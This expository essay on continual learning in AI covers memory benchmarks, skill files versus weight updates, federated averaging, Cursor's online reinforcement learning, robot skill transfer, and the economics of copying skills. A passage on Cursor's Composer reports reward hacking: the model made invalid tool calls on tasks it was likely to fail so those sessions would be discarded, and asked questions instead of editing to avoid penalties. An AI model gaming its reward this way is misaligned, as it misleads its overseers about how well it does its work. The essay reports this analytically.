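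A useful file can also do harm when an agent loads it for the wrong task. In a series of code-repair tasks, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) kept the proposed skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance. Skills can therefore interfere with each other in text as well as in weights, although an operator can stop the interference in text by removing the file or restricting its use.

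### Continual Learning Bench

An agent that improves on the job has to work out for itself what to write down or remember. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested this in six domains.

| Task | Length | What an agent can learn along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 bugs | Where the code is and how to test it |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
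| Predicting survival with an invented disease | 20 datasets | Which patient traits matter across studies |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How sales grow in three cities |

The database contains Amazon products and reviews, but its column names are obscure and its units are inconsistent. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used)/15, and a wrong one scores zero. An agent that remembers what the columns mean needs fewer queries.

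After question 20, the database changes. For instance, the electronics table gains a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one. An agent that relies on its memory of the old column will get an outdated price and no error message.

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once with a fresh start for every question. The normalised gain is

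gain = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r_memory and r_fresh are the average rewards in the two runs and r_max is the highest possible average reward. On the database task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average of 0.551 per question with memory and 0.205 without it. Its gain was 0.346/0.795, or 43.6% of the possible improvement.

The systems differ in what they keep. Plain context keeps the entire history until it no longer fits. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and reads them at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook and updates it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows. The table shows the gain averaged over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where available, and the cost of running all six.

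| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
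| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain context | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain context | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this most clearly for ACE, which gained less than half as much as plain context with the same model and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0 did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad may have done slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain context's lead over Claude Code is well within the margin of error.

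On 25 November 2026, the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only these 12 systems and no newer models. Its scores differ slightly from the paper's. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tie for the highest gain at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gains 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for plain context.

The notepad can help with one task and hurt with another. With it, Sonnet 4.6 made the best sales forecasts of any system, scoring 84% of the maximum, compared with 36% without memory. In poker, the notepad cut the model's average profit per hand from 2.6 times the standard forced bet to 1.0 times.

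The agent also didn't always use the relevant information in its memory. In one survival-prediction run, it had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, but it dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same estimate. In a sales run, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York, then forecast flat sales for five years. A year later, it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same bed.

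### Adapting and retaining

These failures resemble the stability–plasticity dilemma. The agent should have kept its evidence about patients but dropped its old knowledge of the database when the tables changed. Asawa and colleagues measured stability and plasticity separately by splitting each system's gain into two parts. The first part comes from the first problem after each change in the task, such as a new poker opponent, when the agent has only earlier experience to use. The second comes from the problems that follow, when the agent can adapt. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad carried knowledge across changes best, while plain context and Claude Code adapted faster afterwards.

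Text doesn't get overwritten the way weights do, but an agent with a limited context can't read everything it has stored. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that old and new experiences compete for retrieval. An old lesson can remain unchanged in storage and still have no effect because newer notes take its place in the context.

Whether memory seems to help also depends on how the tasks relate to each other. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Some sequences were built so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, while ordinary sequences didn't guarantee this overlap. When the overlap was planned, the systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons. In the ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, the gains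 from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent perform worse. A system that adapts well when old lessons apply may therefore have no way to ignore irrelevant ones.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a related test of newer models. It has 120 tasks written by professionals, each consisting of five work assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The agent's weights stay fixed, but the harness keeps what the agent has stored. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

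These scores don't isolate the effect of learning. An agent that passed 76% of the assignments it reached, without learning anything, would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete about 25% of the tasks, which is close to the reported scores. The exam mainly compares one attempt with two, rather than agents with and without memory. The second attempt, with feedback, raised completion by a median of 5.3 points.

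### Whether text is enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that text can't replace learning in the weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each has one lesson and leaves notes for the next. He says that however long the line, no notes would let the last student play well on the first try. He expects the same of many workplace skills, so an AI that only passes files from session to session couldn't do a whole job as well as a person.

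Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees. *Transformer* quotes his prediction that further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Larger models with better context could then appear to learn on the job even though their weights stayed fixed. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, claims more modestly that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

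Patel's example is convincing for the saxophone because reading about breath and finger control doesn't train them. But a language model that opens a skill file is rarely a complete beginner. In the intrusion-detection task, the model could already write programs and follow instructions, and the file supplied the procedure it lacked. A skill file can also contain a working script for the model to run, and a saxophone student's notes have no equivalent. The analogy fits better when the model lacks the underlying ability, as when a small model can't follow a long chain of reasoning however well someone explains it.

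A discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* contains a more general version of Patel's objection. More evidence helps a learner choose among the ideas it can already represent, but a longer context won't add an idea it can't represent. This might apply to an entirely new field of science, but it is less clear that it applies to learning an employer's accounting rules.

The benchmark results don't support a simple version of Lambert's prediction either. With plain context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but greater general ability didn't guarantee better learning from experience. Models released since may do better.

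More time to work also brings diminishing returns. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance researchers gave models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted a curve to the average score:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β sets the shape of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max is 0.55, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, so the score is about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve. Another twelve hours would add only about 0.02 if the curve still held. For Lambert's prediction to come true, later models would need a higher ceiling or a way to raise it with experience.

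But these results don't prove Patel right. *Continual Learning Bench* didn't test any method that updates weights, so it can't show that such a method would do better. It also has no human scores yet, though Snorkel AI says the team is working on them. A gain of 25% is hard to interpret without them, because a perfect score is sometimes impossible. In the database task, a perfect score would require answering every question without any exploratory queries.

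Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In the *LatentSkill* experiments, skill files worked better as adapters than as text in context, but the hypernetwork that produced the adapters had received extensive extra training. In contrast, writing twenty facts into a model's weights made it forget many of them, although a list of all twenty would easily fit in its context.

### The length and cost of context

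An agent that produced 50 tokens a second would fill a two-million-token context in about 11 hours. It would then have to summarise, search its notes or drop something. Lambert's position therefore depends on longer contexts or better ways of choosing what goes into them.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* treats very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, and estimates that context lengths have grown 30-fold per year. The longest contexts haven't kept up that pace. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in two million tokens in 2024, and in early 2026 the publication *Transformer* still put several models' limits at one to two million. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

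A major drawback of passing skills on as text is the memory it requires. While a model works, it stores numbers for every token in its context to avoid processing earlier text again. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) notes that this store, called the KV cache, grows in proportion to the context's length and can become larger than the model. O'Neill and Partridge conclude that continual learning requires moving information into the weights, though they work for Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure.

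Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes about 131 KB per token at two bytes per number. The cache becomes larger than the model's 16 GB of weights at about 122,000 tokens, and a million tokens would need 131 GB. The median SKILL.md takes about 5 KB on disk but 157 MB in the cache, more than the 88 MB of a rank-16 adapter that covers every matrix in the same model. Servers can reduce this memory use by sharing one cached copy among requests that begin with the same text, and many newer models store less per token.

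Which form uses fewer resources therefore depends on how often an agent needs the skill. A procedure used once a month can stay in a file and take up memory only when needed. A skill used in every request is a better candidate for an adapter, if the developer can train or generate one that works as well as the text.

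## Pooling what many deployed copies learn

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, each doing different work for different users. The copies can easily share text, because the harness can load one copy's notes or skill file into every other copy's context. They can also share weight changes, which is simplest while their weights are still identical.

### Averaging gradients and weights

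Developers already share weight changes during ordinary training. They give several machines the same weights but different examples. Each machine calculates a gradient g from its own examples, and then all of them take the same step using the average:

θ ← θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

This is data-parallel training. If the machines have equal numbers of examples, the average is exactly the gradient that one machine would have calculated from all the examples together. The machines stay identical after every step, and each benefits from examples it never processed.

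Suppose one copy of the two-weight network trains on task A and another on task B, and both start at (1, 1). The first copy already solves A, so its gradient is (0, 0), while the second has a gradient of (−4, 0). Their average is (−2, 0), and with a step size of 0.1 both copies move to (1.2, 1). A's output is now too high, so the first copy's next gradient is (0.4, 0.4), which starts to lower w₂. Further steps bring both copies to (3, −1), which solves both tasks. The first copy's gradients correct errors on A during training, as replay does in a single network.

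Averaging after every step requires constant communication, which is practical inside a data centre but not between phones. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging in 2016 to reduce this communication. Each device trains its copy for a while on its own data and sends back the changed weights. A server averages them and sends the result to the devices for the next round. In the group's experiments, this took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging after every step. Google has used the method to improve word prediction in its phone keyboard without collecting the text that people type.

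The longer the devices train between rounds, the further their weights diverge. If the two copies above each train until they solve their own task, their weights average to (2, 1), which solves neither. A second round starting from that average gives (2.25, 0.75), and after twenty rounds the average is about (2.96, −0.90), close to the joint solution. Repeated averaging works here because one set of weights can solve both tasks. When the devices' tasks require incompatible answers, the average is only a compromise.

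Large models are slow to upload. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, which takes about three and a half hours to send at 10 megabits a second, while a 34 MB adapter takes 27 seconds. But adapters must be averaged carefully, because each stores its change as the product of two factors, B and A. If one device has B = 1 and A = 4 and another has B = 4 and A = 1, both make a change of 4. Averaging the Bs and the As separately gives a change of 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25, instead of 4. Giving every device the same frozen A and training only B avoids this error.

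Copies that have trained separately for a long time can no longer share a gradient, so developers have to merge or distil them instead. Even when the copies are identical, the server has to guard against poisoned contributions.

### Hinton's bandwidth argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that this kind of sharing gives digital networks a fundamental advantage over brains. Analog hardware, he says, could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of each device, but the learned weights would then work only on that device and would be lost when it failed. Another device could acquire the knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, which he describes as slow and painful. Digital hardware uses more energy, but many machines can run the same network, train on different data and average their weight changes. He thinks this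 is why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

People are in the same position as the analog machines, because no two brains have matching connections. On a panel in October 2023, Hinton said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better (CBMM, 2023). He changed his mind that spring while thinking about energy-efficient analog computers. He now suspected that digital networks were a better form of intelligence, one that evolution could not have produced because it needs so much energy.

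His estimates of the advantage vary. The abstract of his June 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, puts it at a factor of millions. In an interview the same month, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said billions. He estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits and that humans communicate at perhaps 10 bits a second, compared with trillions a second for digital copies.

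Suppose two copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange all of them, at two bytes per weight. Each copy sends 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. Two people who talk for an hour at 10 bits a second exchange 36,000 bits. The weights contain about 440 million times as many bits and would take about 51,000 years to send at that rate.

The ratio changes under other assumptions but stays large. In a different interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton counted about one bit per connection, or a trillion bits in total, which is still 28 million times as much as the hour of talk. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a blog post by alexiglad, puts human language at 39 to 60 bits a second, which reduces the speed advantage to a factor of about two billion.

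### Why bits sent are not knowledge gained

These ratios measure how much data moves, which can differ greatly from how much the receiver learns. Two copies with identical weights can exchange all 16 trillion bits and learn nothing. A fully trained model stores only 2 to 4 bits per weight, so most of the bits in its file carry no knowledge. A useful update may contain far less information than that, as TinyLoRA's 26-byte update showed.

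The information in an update also can't exceed what the copies took from their experience. If a thousand copies each receive a thousand ratings of "good" or "bad", the ratings contain at most a million bits, however many weights the update changes. Much of that may be repetition. When all the copies do similar work, averaging their gradients mainly reduces noise, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of copies. Averaging across 10,000 copies then gives a gradient with a hundredth of the noise of one copy's, rather than 10,000 times as much knowledge.

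Someone who already has the background can still learn a lot from a short sentence. "The prices are in cents," for example, could correct every later answer about the Amazon database in *Continual Learning Bench*. Hinton said on the panel that a student learns a new task from a few examples because the student already knows so much, and that a large language model that also starts with a lot of knowledge is not much less efficient.

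A thousand identical copies of a model can gather a thousand hours of varied experience in one hour, and each copy can then benefit from all of it. A thousand people can't do this, even if they spend days telling each other what they learned. But the gain depends on how varied the experience is and how well training extracts the lessons, and a fast connection between the copies doesn't guarantee either.

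### Learning from Cursor's users

Cursor has described a working version of such a loop in two posts about its programming tools. The company collects records of what the deployed copies did, trains one set of weights centrally and sends the new weights to all the servers. As long as the copies were identical, this gives the same update as averaging gradients calculated by each copy, but the company has to collect its users' data.

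The first post, Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, concerns Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a programmer accepted or rejected provided a training signal. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

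0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. The average reward for a suggestion is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and -0.15 at p = 0.1. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Cursor trained the model that makes the suggestions instead of adding a separate program to hide weak ones, because the model had already learned a great deal about code that such a filter could not use. GitHub Copilot appears to have used a filter of this kind in 2022. Cursor's reinforcement learning step is valid only for suggestions that came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor had to release the new weights and wait for people to use them. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

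The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the improvement was in learning when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but narrower than learning to write better code.

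In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, the company's coding agent:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current weights.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards. The signals include whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.
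3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, the new weights go to users who let Cursor choose the model for them.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so new weights can ship several times a day. The company uses real sessions mainly because it can simulate a computer fairly well but not the person giving the instructions.

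Cursor measured the effect by giving some users the old version of Composer 1.5 and others the new one. With the new version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error. The first two also measure what users did rather than whether the code was correct, and a programmer may keep an edit that contains an unnoticed bug.

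The model also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any session in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make such requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

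Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than a simulation does, because people who need working code will object. This argument holds only if users' objections affect the reward. In the second case, the objections evidently did not affect it enough, and the company found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

The loop is an exception to the practice of keeping weights fixed between releases. The model learns from batches rather than from each conversation as it happens, so this isn't continuous learning in the strictest sense. Testing each batch also protects older skills, but only those the tests cover. Cursor is considering versions for particular organisations, which would become forks and could no longer share every update directly.

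### Longer tasks

Most of Composer's sessions gave feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents work alone for longer. Long tasks pose a different problem for Trajectory, the startup that retrains open models for its customers. The usual reinforcement learning compares several attempts from the same starting point, but a customer's live system can't easily be rewound to allow that. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Trajectory's founder, Ronak Malde, described using self-distillation on records of real work, which needs only one attempt at each task.

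With a model of about 120 billion weights and tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls, training became unstable. Accuracy varied widely between runs, and the model began to make errors in its tool calls. It also used words such as "wait" and "but" increasingly often, whereas Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation made such words rarer in mathematics. The difference may arise because the student in a long task can end up far from any route the better-informed teacher would take, so the teacher keeps giving higher probability to words that signal a change of course.

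One of Malde's remedies is to give less weight to the steps where teacher and student disagree most after the student has gone off course. Another is to remove answers from the teacher's hints. For example, if a user can't log in because a security token has expired, the hint becomes an instruction to check the logs. He reported that the 120-billion-weight model then beat reinforcement learning on a set of long office tasks, but gave no scores. As a vendor of the technology, he had little reason to understate its progress, yet he called the current system "pseudo-continual learning" because it still trains in offline batches, and said that a complete solution was far away.

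### Robots with different bodies

Robots with identical network weights can behave differently if their bodies differ. Turning a shoulder joint by one degree moves the tip of a 50-centimetre arm by 0.9 centimetres and the tip of a one-metre arm by 1.7. The same network output can therefore make one robot pick up a cup and another knock it over. Robots of the same design can pool their experience almost as chatbots do, but sharing between different designs requires a network that separates what to do from how a particular body does it.

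Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of Google DeepMind and 21 institutions, tested this in 2023. It combined more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. For training, the researchers described the actions of different arms in a common format of seven numbers for the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the network had to learn from the camera image what the numbers meant for each robot.

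In the clearest test, the researchers asked Google's robot to perform skills that were missing from its own data but appeared in the data for a smaller arm called WidowX.

| Training data | Success on Google's robot |
|---|---|
| Google's robot only (RT-2) | 27.3% |
| Several robots, without the WidowX data | 42.8% |
| Several robots, with the WidowX data (RT-2-X) | 75.8% |

Leaving out the WidowX data removed 33 of the 48.5 points gained, which is good evidence that the skills came from the other robot. But pooling could also lower performance. RT-1-X, a small network with 35 million weights, succeeded in 73% of the tasks that Google's robot already knew, while the same network trained on that robot's data alone succeeded in 92%. RT-2-X, with 55 billion weights, reached 91%, so the smaller network apparently lacked the capacity to control so many different robots. In laboratories with little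 data of their own, however, even RT-1-X usually beat the laboratory's own method, and its average success rate was about 1.5 times as high.

Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025, extended this to robots that differ more. According to Google, the humanoid robot Apollo and a pair of Franka arms could do tasks that the training data showed only on ALOHA 2, a pair of arms fixed to a table. Skills also transferred in the other directions, and the same model controlled all three robots. Each robot had contributed other training data, so the result shows transfer between bodies already in the training data, not to a new one. In both projects the data came mainly from demonstrations that people had arranged, so neither yet has a fleet of robots that learns from its daily work.

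### Forecasts and events

In 2025, prominent researchers disagreed sharply about how soon models would learn continually. Transformer traces the argument to June, when Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

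By early December 2026, no leading company had announced a general model that keeps updating its weights as people use it. Anthropic still promised fixed weights for each named version, and Google's "sleep" phase was a research design. In the November experiment from Illinois, a model edited its own weights, but this was not continual learning because every session started again from the original weights and the gains never accumulated, according to The Rio Times. In one series of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five.

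Whether Douglas was wrong depends on what counts as satisfying. If frequent updates from users' work are enough, Cursor was already making them for coding before his prediction, and Trajectory now offers something similar to other companies. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's platform is open to the public and that Nvidia is a customer. If the standard is a model that learns a new job as a person does and keeps its old skills, the prediction looks likely to fail. Amodei's remark is harder to judge because he gave no date, and the evidence he mentioned isn't public.

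Events so far fit Patel's timetable better, but they don't settle whether the problem is a bottleneck to general intelligence, as he claims and Lambert denies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, says language models would have a transformational impact even without continual learning.

Researchers who work on the problem also disagree about what is missing. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a real solution would require a model to collect its own training data from new experiences and identify the problem it faced. Google's Nested Learning still depends on people to prepare the data, and Liu thought it probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his results were enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI,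 guessed that the field was three to five major papers away from a solution.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation as a remedy for lost plasticity, so their experiments don't show that it would preserve a large language model's old skills. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far too complex for any model to capture in advance, so models have to keep correcting themselves.

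## The economics of skills that can be copied

Each new human worker has to learn a skill from the beginning, even if a million others already have it. A company that trains an AI model pays for the training once, and each further copy costs only the computing it uses. If training costs F, the company runs n copies, and running one copy for a year costs r, then the cost per copy in the first year is

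F/n + r

Suppose training the model (F) costs $10 million and running each copy (r) costs $5,000. With 1,000 copies, each copy's share of the training cost is $10,000, for a total of $15,000 per copy. With a million copies, the share falls to $10 and the total to $5,010. Teaching the same skill to people at $50,000 each costs less than training the model if fewer than 200 people need it. Copying is therefore better suited to skills that many employers want, and rare skills may stay with people for longer.

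### Copying workers and teams

Patel builds on this cost structure in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast). He imagines AI workers that can do almost anything a person can, including equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of Google's best-known engineers. Google could run a million such workers, each with the original's judgement and tacit knowledge (what an expert knows but has never written down). Because the company would spread the training cost over all the copies, it could afford to give them more expertise than any one person has time to acquire, such as doctorates in every relevant field.

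A company could also copy a small team that has worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. Copies of one chief executive could replace the middle managers, and a central model would absorb what all the copies learned. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for that central model, since a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

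The writer Gwern Branwen has pointed out that successful companies can't reproduce themselves this way today because they consist of people. Patel also draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because they avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work on the open market. If AI makes coordination inside a company much cheaper, companies should grow. Patel doesn't conclude that one company would take over the economy, because a company's internal plans can stop matching what customers want unless profits and losses correct them.

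If companies could copy skills from one neural network to another, labour would no longer set them apart, so intellectual property would matter more. General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but it still wouldn't have the millions of hours of driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software.

Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay assumes that a model has already acquired the tacit knowledge, but current training methods are poor at teaching it. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them could miss a mistake that one colleague with a different background would catch.

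### Increasing returns to computing

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped Patel develop his essay, give the point about training costs a mathematical form in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Let T be the computing spent on training a model and I the computing spent on running it. Their model of output is

output = k × I × T^c

where k and c are constants. The formula follows from two assumptions. Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so output is proportional to I. A developer can also trade one kind of computing for the other, so that x times as much training allows x^c times less computing in use for the same output. Distillation into a smaller model is one way to make this trade.

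Earlier estimates put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling either the number of copies or the amount of training doubles output. Doubling both uses twice as much computing but quadruples output. Human economies also have increasing returns, because more people produce more research, which makes everyone more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that AI would have this advantage as well as the gain from copying.

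The formula implies that larger companies would have lower costs per unit. With c = 1, a company produces a given output most cheaply when it spends equally on training and running, and its total cost is then proportional to the square root of output. A company with four times its rival's output would have twice the total cost, and so half the cost per unit.

Erdil and Besiroglu also model an economy in which AI makes the chips that AI runs on. If K is the stock of chips and half of them do training, then

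dK/dt = ½KT and dT/dt = ½K

Starting from K = T = 1, the stock of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time. The next doubling takes 0.65 and the one after that 0.43. At about 3.14 units of time, the equations give an infinite number of chips. No real economy can produce that many, and the model leaves out anything that would slow growth, such as chips wearing out.

The trade-off between computing used for training and computing used for running a model usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and for any task, training beyond some amount brings no useful improvement. Prices would also fall as output rose. If doubling the computing quadrupled output but halved the price, revenue would only double. The measured trade-offs are therefore reasonable evidence of increasing returns over a limited range, but explosive growth is an extrapolation.

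### Learning every job at once

In the Epoch AI model, AI systems improve with more training but don't learn from the work they do. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that deployed copies of a model might eventually learn on the job and pool what they learn. One model would then be learning every job in the economy, and might quickly become a superintelligence in practice without further advances in algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The claim applies only after someone has solved continual learning, which probably requires new algorithms.

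In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that learning from few examples might take a great deal of computing, which would slow the explosion. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon do training runs of 10²⁷ operations, or roughly 3,300 lifetimes. But if a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, using a similar amount of computing, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman.

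Running the copies also takes computing capacity. A company can copy a weight file in minutes, but it can't obtain processors for a million extra copies that quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* from November 2026 reports that computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, and capacity for running AI agents 4.6-fold. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take almost five years for computing capacity and three for agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year.

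Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave another reason to expect less than an explosion. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, but the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suggested that improvement could follow a power law in the number of copies. If, for illustration, the error rate were proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the number of copies, going from 1,000 copies to a million would only halve it.

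Some lessons also have little value outside one workplace. Patel describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a standard problem and a model could easily be trained for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the training might have to start again for the next laboratory. In the cost formula, n would be close to 1. In a related argument, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place and that no central planner can collect it all.

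Patel uses the example to explain why current AI can't replace many workers. A model that learned like a person could pick up each laboratory's habits on site, but pooling those habits across laboratories would add little.

### Being ahead, switching and sharing data

By August 2026, Patel had moved partly away from his argument that competition would prevent a runaway leader. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he predicts that the company with the best model will attract the most demanding work, learn from it and move further ahead. The two arguments are compatible if the leader's advantage grows but stays small. In the example with n^−0.1, a company with a tenth of its rival's deployed copies would make only 26% more errors.

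The evidence so far suggests a small advantage. When Cursor updated its model using real sessions, the model improved modestly on Cursor's own measures. Patel observed in December that earlier feedback loops, including user engagement and training on model-written data, hadn't stopped the leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so. But those loops didn't involve a model that learned continually on the job, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of one that does.

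Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner, because they get no customer feedback on a model until they release it. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026. A developer also learns from internal use, but mostly about its own kind of work. But an early release gives rivals more time to distil the model.

Another prediction is that customers will find it harder to switch suppliers. Today, someone can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If a model had spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. Suppose such a model saves a company $500,000 a year more than a new one would, and a replacement needs six months to catch up at a steady rate. Switching would cost the company about $125,000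 in lost savings, so the supplier could overcharge by almost that much in total before the company had a reason to leave.

The size of this barrier depends on how quickly models learn. If the replacement caught up in six weeks, the loss would be only about $29,000, so better continual learning could weaken the lock-in that Patel expects it to create. The barrier also depends on where the learning is stored and who controls it. Customers can move skill files to another company's model, and they can retrain a new model if they have kept suitable records of their work, but they can't take weights that the old supplier owns.

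People still switch models easily where software makes it simple. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that weekly use of one new Tencent model rose 379% to 14.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and OpenRouter attracts users who want to switch. The figure also comes from today's market, where models don't yet accumulate much knowledge of each customer.

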